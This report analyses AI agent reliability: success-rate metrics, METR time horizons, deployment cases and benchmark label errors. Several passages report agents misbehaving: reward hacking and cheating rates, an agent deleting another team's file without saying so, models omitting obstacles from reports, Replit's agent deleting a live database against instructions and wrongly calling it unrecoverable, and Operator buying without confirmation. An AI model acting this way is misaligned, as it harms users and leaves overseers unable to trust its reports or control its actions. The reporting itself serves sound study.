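The more accurate an agent is, the less inconsistent it can be on the tasks in a test. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, can lie anywhere between 59% and 90%. At 99%, it must lie between 95% and 99%. This partly supports the objection some people raise that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that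 current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with reworded requests or keep its remaining errors small.

Consistency is also not always desirable. A firm that uses AI to suggest product names wants different suggestions each time. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to weight each dimension to suit their purpose. They also argue that such tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind three public failures, involving Replit's coding agent, OpenAI's Operator and New York City's business chatbot. However, they matched these incidents to metrics after the event and did not test the systems.

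### Small errors over many steps

As in the O-ring model, success rates multiply across the steps of an agent's task. If a task has 70 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 49% chance (0.99 to the 70th power) of completing the whole task. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to 0.15%, unless it can notice and correct some of its mistakes.

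METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how well agents handle long tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

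In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Few employers would accept an employee who fails half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more for adoption. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. The risk of failure is then the same for every minute of human work, and success falls off with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and the horizon at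 a success rate r is

h × log₂(1/r).

An agent with a half-life of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. It can therefore seem ready for a week of engineering work that someone will test, but not for an hour of unsupervised work where failure would have serious consequences.

The formula also gives a rough idea of the delay that a demand for reliability could cause. The 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so it needs about six doublings to reach the same length. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do 27-hour tasks with 99% success about 22 months after they could do them with 50% success. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, the wait would be about three and a half years.

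### Is the risk really constant?

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that the risk probably isn't constant and that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". The hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next minute of human work, given that the agent has not failed so far. Other researchers have fitted a more flexible curve, in which a shape parameter of 1 means constant risk and a lower value means the risk falls during a task. One of them, Hamilton, found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

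A falling risk may sound like good news for reliability, and it is for very long tasks. For short ones it is bad news. If two agents have the same 50% horizon and one is more likely to fail early, that agent is less dependable on short tasks. The figures for a 27-hour horizon are:

| Success rate required | Constant risk | Shape 0.9 | Shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
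| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fit the lower values. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the half-life formula predicts from this an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's figure was 25 minutes.

Part of that shortfall may come from the choice of curve. METR's standard curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. METR (2026) estimates that reasonable alternatives would shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If GPT-5's figures changed by the full amounts, its 50% horizon would be less than twice its 80% horizon, a smaller gap than constant risk predicts. Estimates of a 99% horizon are even less reliable because they extend the same curves much further.

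*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a curve across many tasks cannot show how risk changes within any one of them. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, but is high on some tasks and low on others. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails on nearly all the high-risk ones, and its remaining successes come mostly from the low-risk ones. The average curve then flattens, as it would if the agent's risk fell as it worked. Demographers have long known the same effect in death rates. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can show whether the curve flattens because risk differs between tasks or because it falls within them.

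METR's repeated runs suggest that success depends a great deal on the task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time. GPT-5 was thus somewhere between the two agents at the start of this section. It would have passed five runs in a row on at least a third of these tasks, compared with 3% if it had a 50% chance of success on every run.

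This is encouraging for a firm that can find out which third its tasks fall into. It could hand over two-hour tasks that the agent always completes, without waiting for the 99% horizon to reach two hours. For a task that comes up every week, a few trial runs may be enough to find out. For a new task, the firm needs some other sign that the agent will succeed, such as confidence scores that separate successes from failures, but this discrimination mostly got worse on GAIA. METR typically runs each task six times, so "always" usually means only six successes out of six, which an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would achieve on more than half of such tasks.

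### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. An agent that completed 100 tasks without a failure might still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. One faulty task among the hundred would make a perfect agent appear to fail 1% of the time.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is a reasonable guess about how fast they will grow. A 99% horizon of 23 minutes that doubles every 3.6 months will pass six hours in a little over 14 months. Until then, a firm that needs 99% success on six-hour tasks has to check the work or do it another way.

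The measured horizons are also very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

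### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because each has full instructions and a clear criterion for success, and requires no knowledge of the organisation or of earlier conversations. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague could do more in that time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

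The November update included some work that computers cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and report that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well.

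Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing by 33 would reduce a horizon of 8.7 hours to 16 minutes. Some of the difference may come from Naam's method, because it converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons, and the companies may not measure horizons the way METR does. The direction of the gap is still consistent with METR's own warning about messy work.

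A published horizon is therefore a poor substitute for a trial by the insurer. Insurance claims differ from software tasks in length, clarity and how their results can be checked. The insurer would learn more about pass^5 and where failures cluster by running fifty of its own past tasks five times each, though this could not confirm a 99% success rate.

### Failures that do not show

These measurements all depend on someone being able to tell a success from a failure. Agents sometimes produce work that looks finished when it is not, or reach the stated goal in a way the user would have forbidden. In one form of this, which researchers call reward hacking, the agent satisfies the test or the wording of the instruction without doing the job properly.

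In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

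| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too wide to be chance, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The insurer also can't tell from an average over 25 scenarios how often an agent would cheat on its claims, which may offer more or fewer opportunities to do so. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

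Low rates of cheating do not rule out other hidden failures. One of the two GPT-6.2 models had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

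Suppose the insurer's agent cannot open a surveyor's report, settles the claim from the photographs alone and writes a fluent letter that doesn't mention the report. A checker who reads only the letter will probably approve it. To catch the error, the checker has to find out which documents the agent opened, which takes longer than reading the letter. If the agent had written that the report was missing, the check would have taken seconds.

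In the cost formula, hidden failures lower s, the share of errors that a check catches. With an error rate of 5% and a loss of $10,000 per error, the insurer's $8 check brought the cost of a claim to $59.40 when it caught 90% of errors. If it catches only 60%, the cost rises to $209.10, even though the error rate is the same. It would then be worth paying up to about $150 more per claim for a check that caught 90% again. A new model that made half as many errors, but hid them well enough that the $8 check caught only 60%, would cost $108.80 per claim, compared with $59.40 for the older model with its obvious errors.

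Hidden failures also distort the tests that firms use to choose a model. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. METR uses both software and manual review to screen its runs for cheating, and rescores them where necessary, which is one reason its evaluations take at least one to two weeks. A firm that runs its own trial without such screening may overestimate r and then spend too little on checks.

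Reviewing an AI agent's logs can reveal much of its overreach and deception. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 incidents involved both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none of the incidents did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. A person or other software still has to read the logs, so an organisation that budgeted only for a quick look at the finished work will spend more on checks than it planned.

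## Customer service, office work and software: what happened when firms deployed AI

Tests measure how often AI systems fail, but evidence of how organisations respond to failures comes from deployments. The best-known deployments are a selected sample, mostly ones that went wrong. Reporters are more likely to write about a chatbot that tells businesses to break the law than one that answers questions about parking permits correctly for two years. Firms also have little reason to announce a project that failed before anyone outside noticed. Publicised cases can still show how errors harm organisations and whether that harm leads them to end a deployment.

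### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in 2024 that its customer service chatbot did the work of 700 people. By December it was saying that it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

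Klarna's new scheme had two people in it when Siemiatkowski described it, and the company was still not replacing employees who left. This does not fit well with the common interpretation that AI had failed and people were getting their jobs back, and Siemiatkowski has since said that the headlines were wrong. According to OODA Loop, he said the chatbot handled about 1.3 million requests a month, work that would once have taken about 800 people. On Klarna's figures, the chatbot was doing more work after the supposed reversal than before it.

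The quality problems with Klarna's chatbot seem to have come more from its limited abilities than from errors. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's help pages, invented nothing and quickly passed him to a person. At launch it couldn't tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service. A chatbot like this makes few errors because it attempts little, so the firm still has to employ people to answer the remaining questions.

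Klarna has since made this division of labour a policy, which Siemiatkowski described in a February 2026 interview covered by CX Foundation (2026). The chatbot takes easy questions, such as whether a payment has arrived, while people, some of them recruited from among Klarna's customers, provide what he calls a "VIP experience". CX Dive adds that the staff whom the chatbot replaced had worked for outsourcing companies, which moved them to other clients. Klarna credits AI with much of its improved productivity since late 2022, a period in which its headcount fell by 49%. Because that headcount never included the outsourced staff, the fall is weak evidence about customer service. Siemiatkowski expects further cuts by 2030. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that in November 2026 the company gave some early users an assistant that also handles returns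 and bookings. Nearly all of these figures come from Klarna, which has an interest in impressing its shareholders.

### Commonwealth Bank and 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

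The bank had misjudged how much work would be left for people. Even its own figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak support for the cuts, since it comes to about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 employees, a light load for a call centre. The bank did not mention errors by the bot in its explanation. If other calls had increased, it might have reversed the cuts even with a bot that never misunderstood a caller. So although the case is good evidence that firms overestimate what AI will save them, it does little to show that unreliable outputs are the reason.

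### New York City's chatbot

Errors played a much more direct part in New York, where the city put a chatbot online in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about its rules. Journalists tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that its answers would have led employers to take a cut of workers' tips, landlords to turn away tenants with housing vouchers and shops to refuse cash, all against the law. According to Rabanser and colleagues, ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers.

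The city kept the chatbot but added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, improved some of the answers and seems to have restricted the questions it would take. In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope again, to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes what happened when auditors then tested it. Asked about disposing of business waste, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when the auditors repeated the question. It could answer a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the response. Agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests had the same trouble with reworded requests.

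The auditors and the city's technology office disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The office claimed more than 95% accuracy, while the auditors used all questions as the base and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They disagreed even more about user satisfaction. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the people who gave a rating were dissatisfied, while the office divided the complaints by all the questions and got about 2%. The auditors' figure is too high if annoyed people were more likely to leave a rating, and the office's calculation counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

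In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of about half a million dollars as an example of waste. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The saving was about 0.004% of a $12 billion budget gap, so money alone doesn't explain the decision. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reports of wrong answers and suggested the cut.

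The chatbot was nevertheless expensive for how little people used it. Its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If people had asked questions at the summer 2025 rate throughout its 28 months online, that would be about $19 per question, excluding running costs. Bad answers may be one reason so few people asked.

About two years passed between the first reports of illegal advice and the chatbot's removal. The mayor who had launched it responded to the errors with disclaimers and promises, and it was shut down by his successor, who had no stake in it. The city continued to use AI for other tasks. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that the transport department was expanding a trial of AI traffic sensors and that residents could upload a photograph for AI to match to the right city service. Staff in several offices had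 used ChatGPT to draft emails and suggest interview questions. Most errors in these uses do little harm, or a member of staff sees them first.

### Employment in call centres

Call centre employment is shrinking worldwide, which suggests that reversals like those at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are not typical. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from the year before. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment stalled or fell after the launch of ChatGPT while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Other causes specific to call centres remain possible, such as better self-service websites.

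Fortune (2026) reported in May that employment in offshore call centres was still growing. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to the magazine that AI makes it easier to trade labour across languages, which would send more of the work abroad. Others think that AI's weaknesses will keep people in these jobs. Harrington's explanation would hold even if AI made no errors, so the growth abroad is not in itself evidence that AI is unreliable.

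A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is small compared with what the industry hopes for. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Errors, long contracts, slow installation and a growing number of customers may each explain part of the difference. Averages can also hide larger changes for some workers. The 16% relative fall in young people's employment that Catalini and colleagues cite comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that the fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

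### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, and lawyers and people representing themselves have included these citations in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a party relied on invented material. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and about 712 in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between December and October.

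More lawyers now use the models, opponents have learned to look for false citations, and judges now write about them, so growth on this scale doesn't mean that the models have become worse. Courts also receive millions of filings a year, and nobody knows how many false citations pass unnoticed. The count is better evidence that people keep using an unreliable tool after years of warnings. Willison had expected the first publicised case, in 2023, to put other lawyers off, but it evidently did not.

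Fabricated cases should be among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones, and the tribunal referred the lawyer to a professional regulator. Checking whether each authority existed would have caught only the fabricated one.

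Specialist software reduces the problem but does not remove it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found false or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of responses from legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The tools may have improved since then, but at those rates a lawyer would have needed to check every answer.

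Courts have mostly responded by punishing people who do not check AI output. UNC Law Library also describes a change to one American state's court rules, which now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule lets lawyers use AI but makes them responsible for checking it. Checking may be harder for small practices. Stanford CIS found that the firms in a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers were overwhelmingly small or solo practices. Large firms may check more, or they may have more staff to catch a bad citation before it reaches a judge.

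### Deloitte's refund and "workslop"

The consultancy Deloitte made the same kind of mistake in a report for the Australian government. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and the department said the recommendations stood. The error didn't slow Deloitte's own adoption of AI. Within days of the news, the firm announced plans to offer Anthropic's Claude to its nearly half a million employees worldwide.

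Most poor AI output never makes the news because a colleague fixes it. In a Harvard Business Review article, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) called such output "workslop", meaning material that looks like good work but leaves the recipient to fix or finish it. The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, surveyed 1,150 American office workers, about 40% of whom said they had received workslop in the previous month. These workers estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers valued this time at $186 a month for each person affected. For a company with 10,000 employees, this comes to around $9 million a year.

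The figure is a loose estimate of a real loss. It relies on recipients' memories and on their guesses that a colleague had used AI. The survey did not compare the loss with the time that AI saved the sender, or with the time people spent repairing bad work before 2022. BetterUp also has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells training that might help.

### Developers with a stopwatch

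*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%.

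The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time writing requests, waiting, reading the output and cleaning it up. METR therefore measured premise 3 directly, and found that checking and repair took more time than the AI saved. The result applies to people who could do the work fast without help, on large projects with strict standards. The difference between what the developers believed and what METR measured also casts doubt on every survey that asks workers how much time AI has saved or lost them, including the workslop survey.

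METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. A negative figure means that developers finished faster when they could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning members of that group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, and that it needed a different study design to measure how much more. The 19% slowdown is a sound result about early 2025, but it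 is little evidence about the tools of late 2026.

By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind. The company reported that month that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person may step in because the AI made a mistake or because only the person knows what the change is for, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often the AI failed. In either case, the company has adopted AI extensively but still pays people to work alongside it.

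### Agents that act

An AI agent that can make changes itself can do damage before anyone can check its work. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted the application's live database, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the databases used for development from those used by customers. Engineers have long done this to protect data from human mistakes, and it meant Replit could limit the damage without making the agent more accurate.

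OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, caused a smaller loss in early 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it bought some through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, although OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before any purchase. That summer OpenAI folded Operator into a broader ChatGPT agent, which could also shop, and closed the separate product.

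The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents can complete paid work from start to finish. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

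The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Many failures were obvious, such as damaged files or missing parts. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An agent that fails on 59% of projects can still be worth trying. Suppose a client gives each $630 project to the agent first and hires a freelancer only if the result is bad. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client saves money only if running the agent and reviewing its work cost less than about $16 per project. At 41.3%, the client can spend up to about $260. Many clients could review a short video for far less than that, but fewer could do so for a set of building plans, because a fault may not show until construction starts. Within 13 months, unreliable output went from ruling out nearly all such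 use to ruling out mainly work that is hard to check. This calculation ignores delay and assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

### Which deployments lasted

None of the organisations that reversed course gave errors as the only reason. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed an excessive focus on cost and the lower quality that followed. Commonwealth Bank, under pressure from a union, blamed its own assessment of how many staff it needed. New York's mayor named both poor answers and expense. Customer dislike was an acknowledged factor only at Klarna, where Siemiatkowski admitted that the claim that a chatbot did the work of 700 people had angered the public, and promised that customers could always speak to a person. These stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because a new mayor gains by calling his predecessor's project wasteful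 and a bank would rather admit to a flawed assessment than to a bad product.

The quality of the AI only partly predicts which deployments survived, as some organisations tolerated errors for years. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability "non-negotiable" for bots that deal with customers. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach at least 99.9% before unpredictable errors stopped mattering. New York's chatbot gave legal information with accuracy well below that level, yet stayed online for 28 months. Ivanova reports that McDonald's drive-through AI once gave a customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets, and that the company ended the trial after three years.

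In each of the surviving uses, the organisation kept someone to do what the AI could not, and so gave up part of the saving. Klarna's chatbot takes questions with short factual answers and passes the rest to a person. At Google DeepMind, a person steers most of the changes. Lawyers who use AI and avoid trouble read the cases it cites. New York had no such person between the chatbot and the business owner. Its disclaimer left the checking to the owner, who had come to the chatbot because the rules were hard to find out.

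It also matters how easily an organisation can reverse job cuts. Commonwealth Bank could undo its decision within weeks because the 45 employees had not yet left. If it had acted on the same mistaken forecast a year earlier, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while calls went unanswered. A firm unsure how well its AI will perform therefore has a reason to deploy it early but delay cutting staff, which can make AI look widely used but barely profitable.

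## Training data that does not fit the use

Most of the deployments described so far ran on general language models, which an organisation can use without collecting any training data. A fraud detector or a price forecast, however, usually starts from the organisation's own records, which were kept for some other purpose. Data quality therefore depends on the use. An insurer's payment ledger may be accurate to the cent and give the accountants all they need, yet be a poor basis for a model that decides claims, because it shows how much the insurer paid but not why.

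### From bad data to wrong outputs

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "fraud" or "honest". If clerks mislabel 5% of claims at random, the model gets conflicting answers for similar claims, but it may still learn the right rule because most of the answers are correct. If the clerks always make the same mistake, such as recording withdrawn claims as "refused", the model learns that mistake as the rule.

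Records can also leave out the cases that matter most. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, describe a team in India that built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed the predictions, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Following the model's predictions could have sent scarce patrols to the wrong places.

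Even complete records may contain too few examples of a rare event. If 0.1% of the insurer's 20,000 past claims involve subsidence, where the ground under a house sinks, the insurer has 20 examples. If it sets aside a fifth of them for testing, it has 16 to train a model on and 4 to test it with. A model that recognises all four may still be poor, because a model that recognises only 47% of such claims would recognise all four about one time in twenty.

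Training data often records only a proxy for what the organisation wants to know. An insurer wants to find fraud, but its files show only the fraud that investigators proved and list undetected fraud as honest claims. A model trained on these files learns to find the kind of fraud that investigators already catch.

Leakage means that the training data contain information nobody will have when the system is in use. Suppose each old claim has a field for the investigator's name, which staff filled in only once they suspected fraud. A model could find nearly all the fraud in the old claims by looking for a name in that field. On a new claim the field is always empty, so the model would miss nearly every fraud. The antibiotics variable in Epic's sepsis tool was a fault of this kind.

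Finally, data go out of date. If building costs have risen by 20% since the insurer collected its invoices, a model that estimates repair costs from them will lead the insurer to offer customers about a sixth too little.

A test on records from the same files usually fails to reveal these faults, as with the withdrawn claims. Leakage even raises the score, so experienced engineers distrust results that look too good.

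### Training, supplying facts and testing

The insurer can use its old claims to train a model, to give a general model facts to look up, or to test a system by comparing its decisions with the recorded ones. People often call the claims "the data" in all three uses, but the same mistake has different consequences in each.

An error in training data can affect any output until somebody retrains the model. An error in a document the model looks up affects only the answers that draw on that document, and correcting it helps at once. An error in test data doesn't change the outputs, but it can lead the insurer to reject a good system or deploy a bad one.

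Test data need to be more accurate than the system under test. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, so nobody can use that test to show that a system meets a 99% requirement. To score 99%, a system would have to reproduce at least four fifths of the wrong labels. For yes-or-no decisions, a system that scores 95% on this test could have a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%.

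Wrong labels in test data can delay adoption even when the AI makes no mistakes. Where an error costs $10,000, the insurer could tolerate an error rate of about 2.2%. If 5% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect system would appear to have a 5% error rate, more than twice that limit, and the insurer would reject it.

The faulty labels matter more as a system gets better. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, about 17% of its apparent failures come from wrong labels. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 84%.

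### Errors in standard tests

Researchers long treated the labels in well-known test sets as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten of these sets, covering images, text and sound, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

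On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the datasets. The error rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of drawings. It was nearly 6% in ImageNet, which was the standard test of image recognition for years. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag as possible errors.

Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet. But larger models reproduced more of the systematic mistakes, and one small model would have ranked above a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher. A firm whose data contains more labelling errors than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model.

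Tests for AI agents have similar faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench, the customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used. In one task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the airline's policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. This customer did not want to do either, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks, the instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card" when only one of them counted as correct.

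Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the airline tasks capped scores at roughly 70%. They repaired the tasks and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Some of the gain probably came from clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier as well as making the marking fairer. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Agents also looked better calibrated on those tasks, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

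Some faults remain in the test's successor, τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to cancel two bookings and give the total cost of any other flights. The agent adds $402 and $306 and correctly answers $708, but it fails because the answer key lists $1,628, which includes the flights the customer wanted to cancel.

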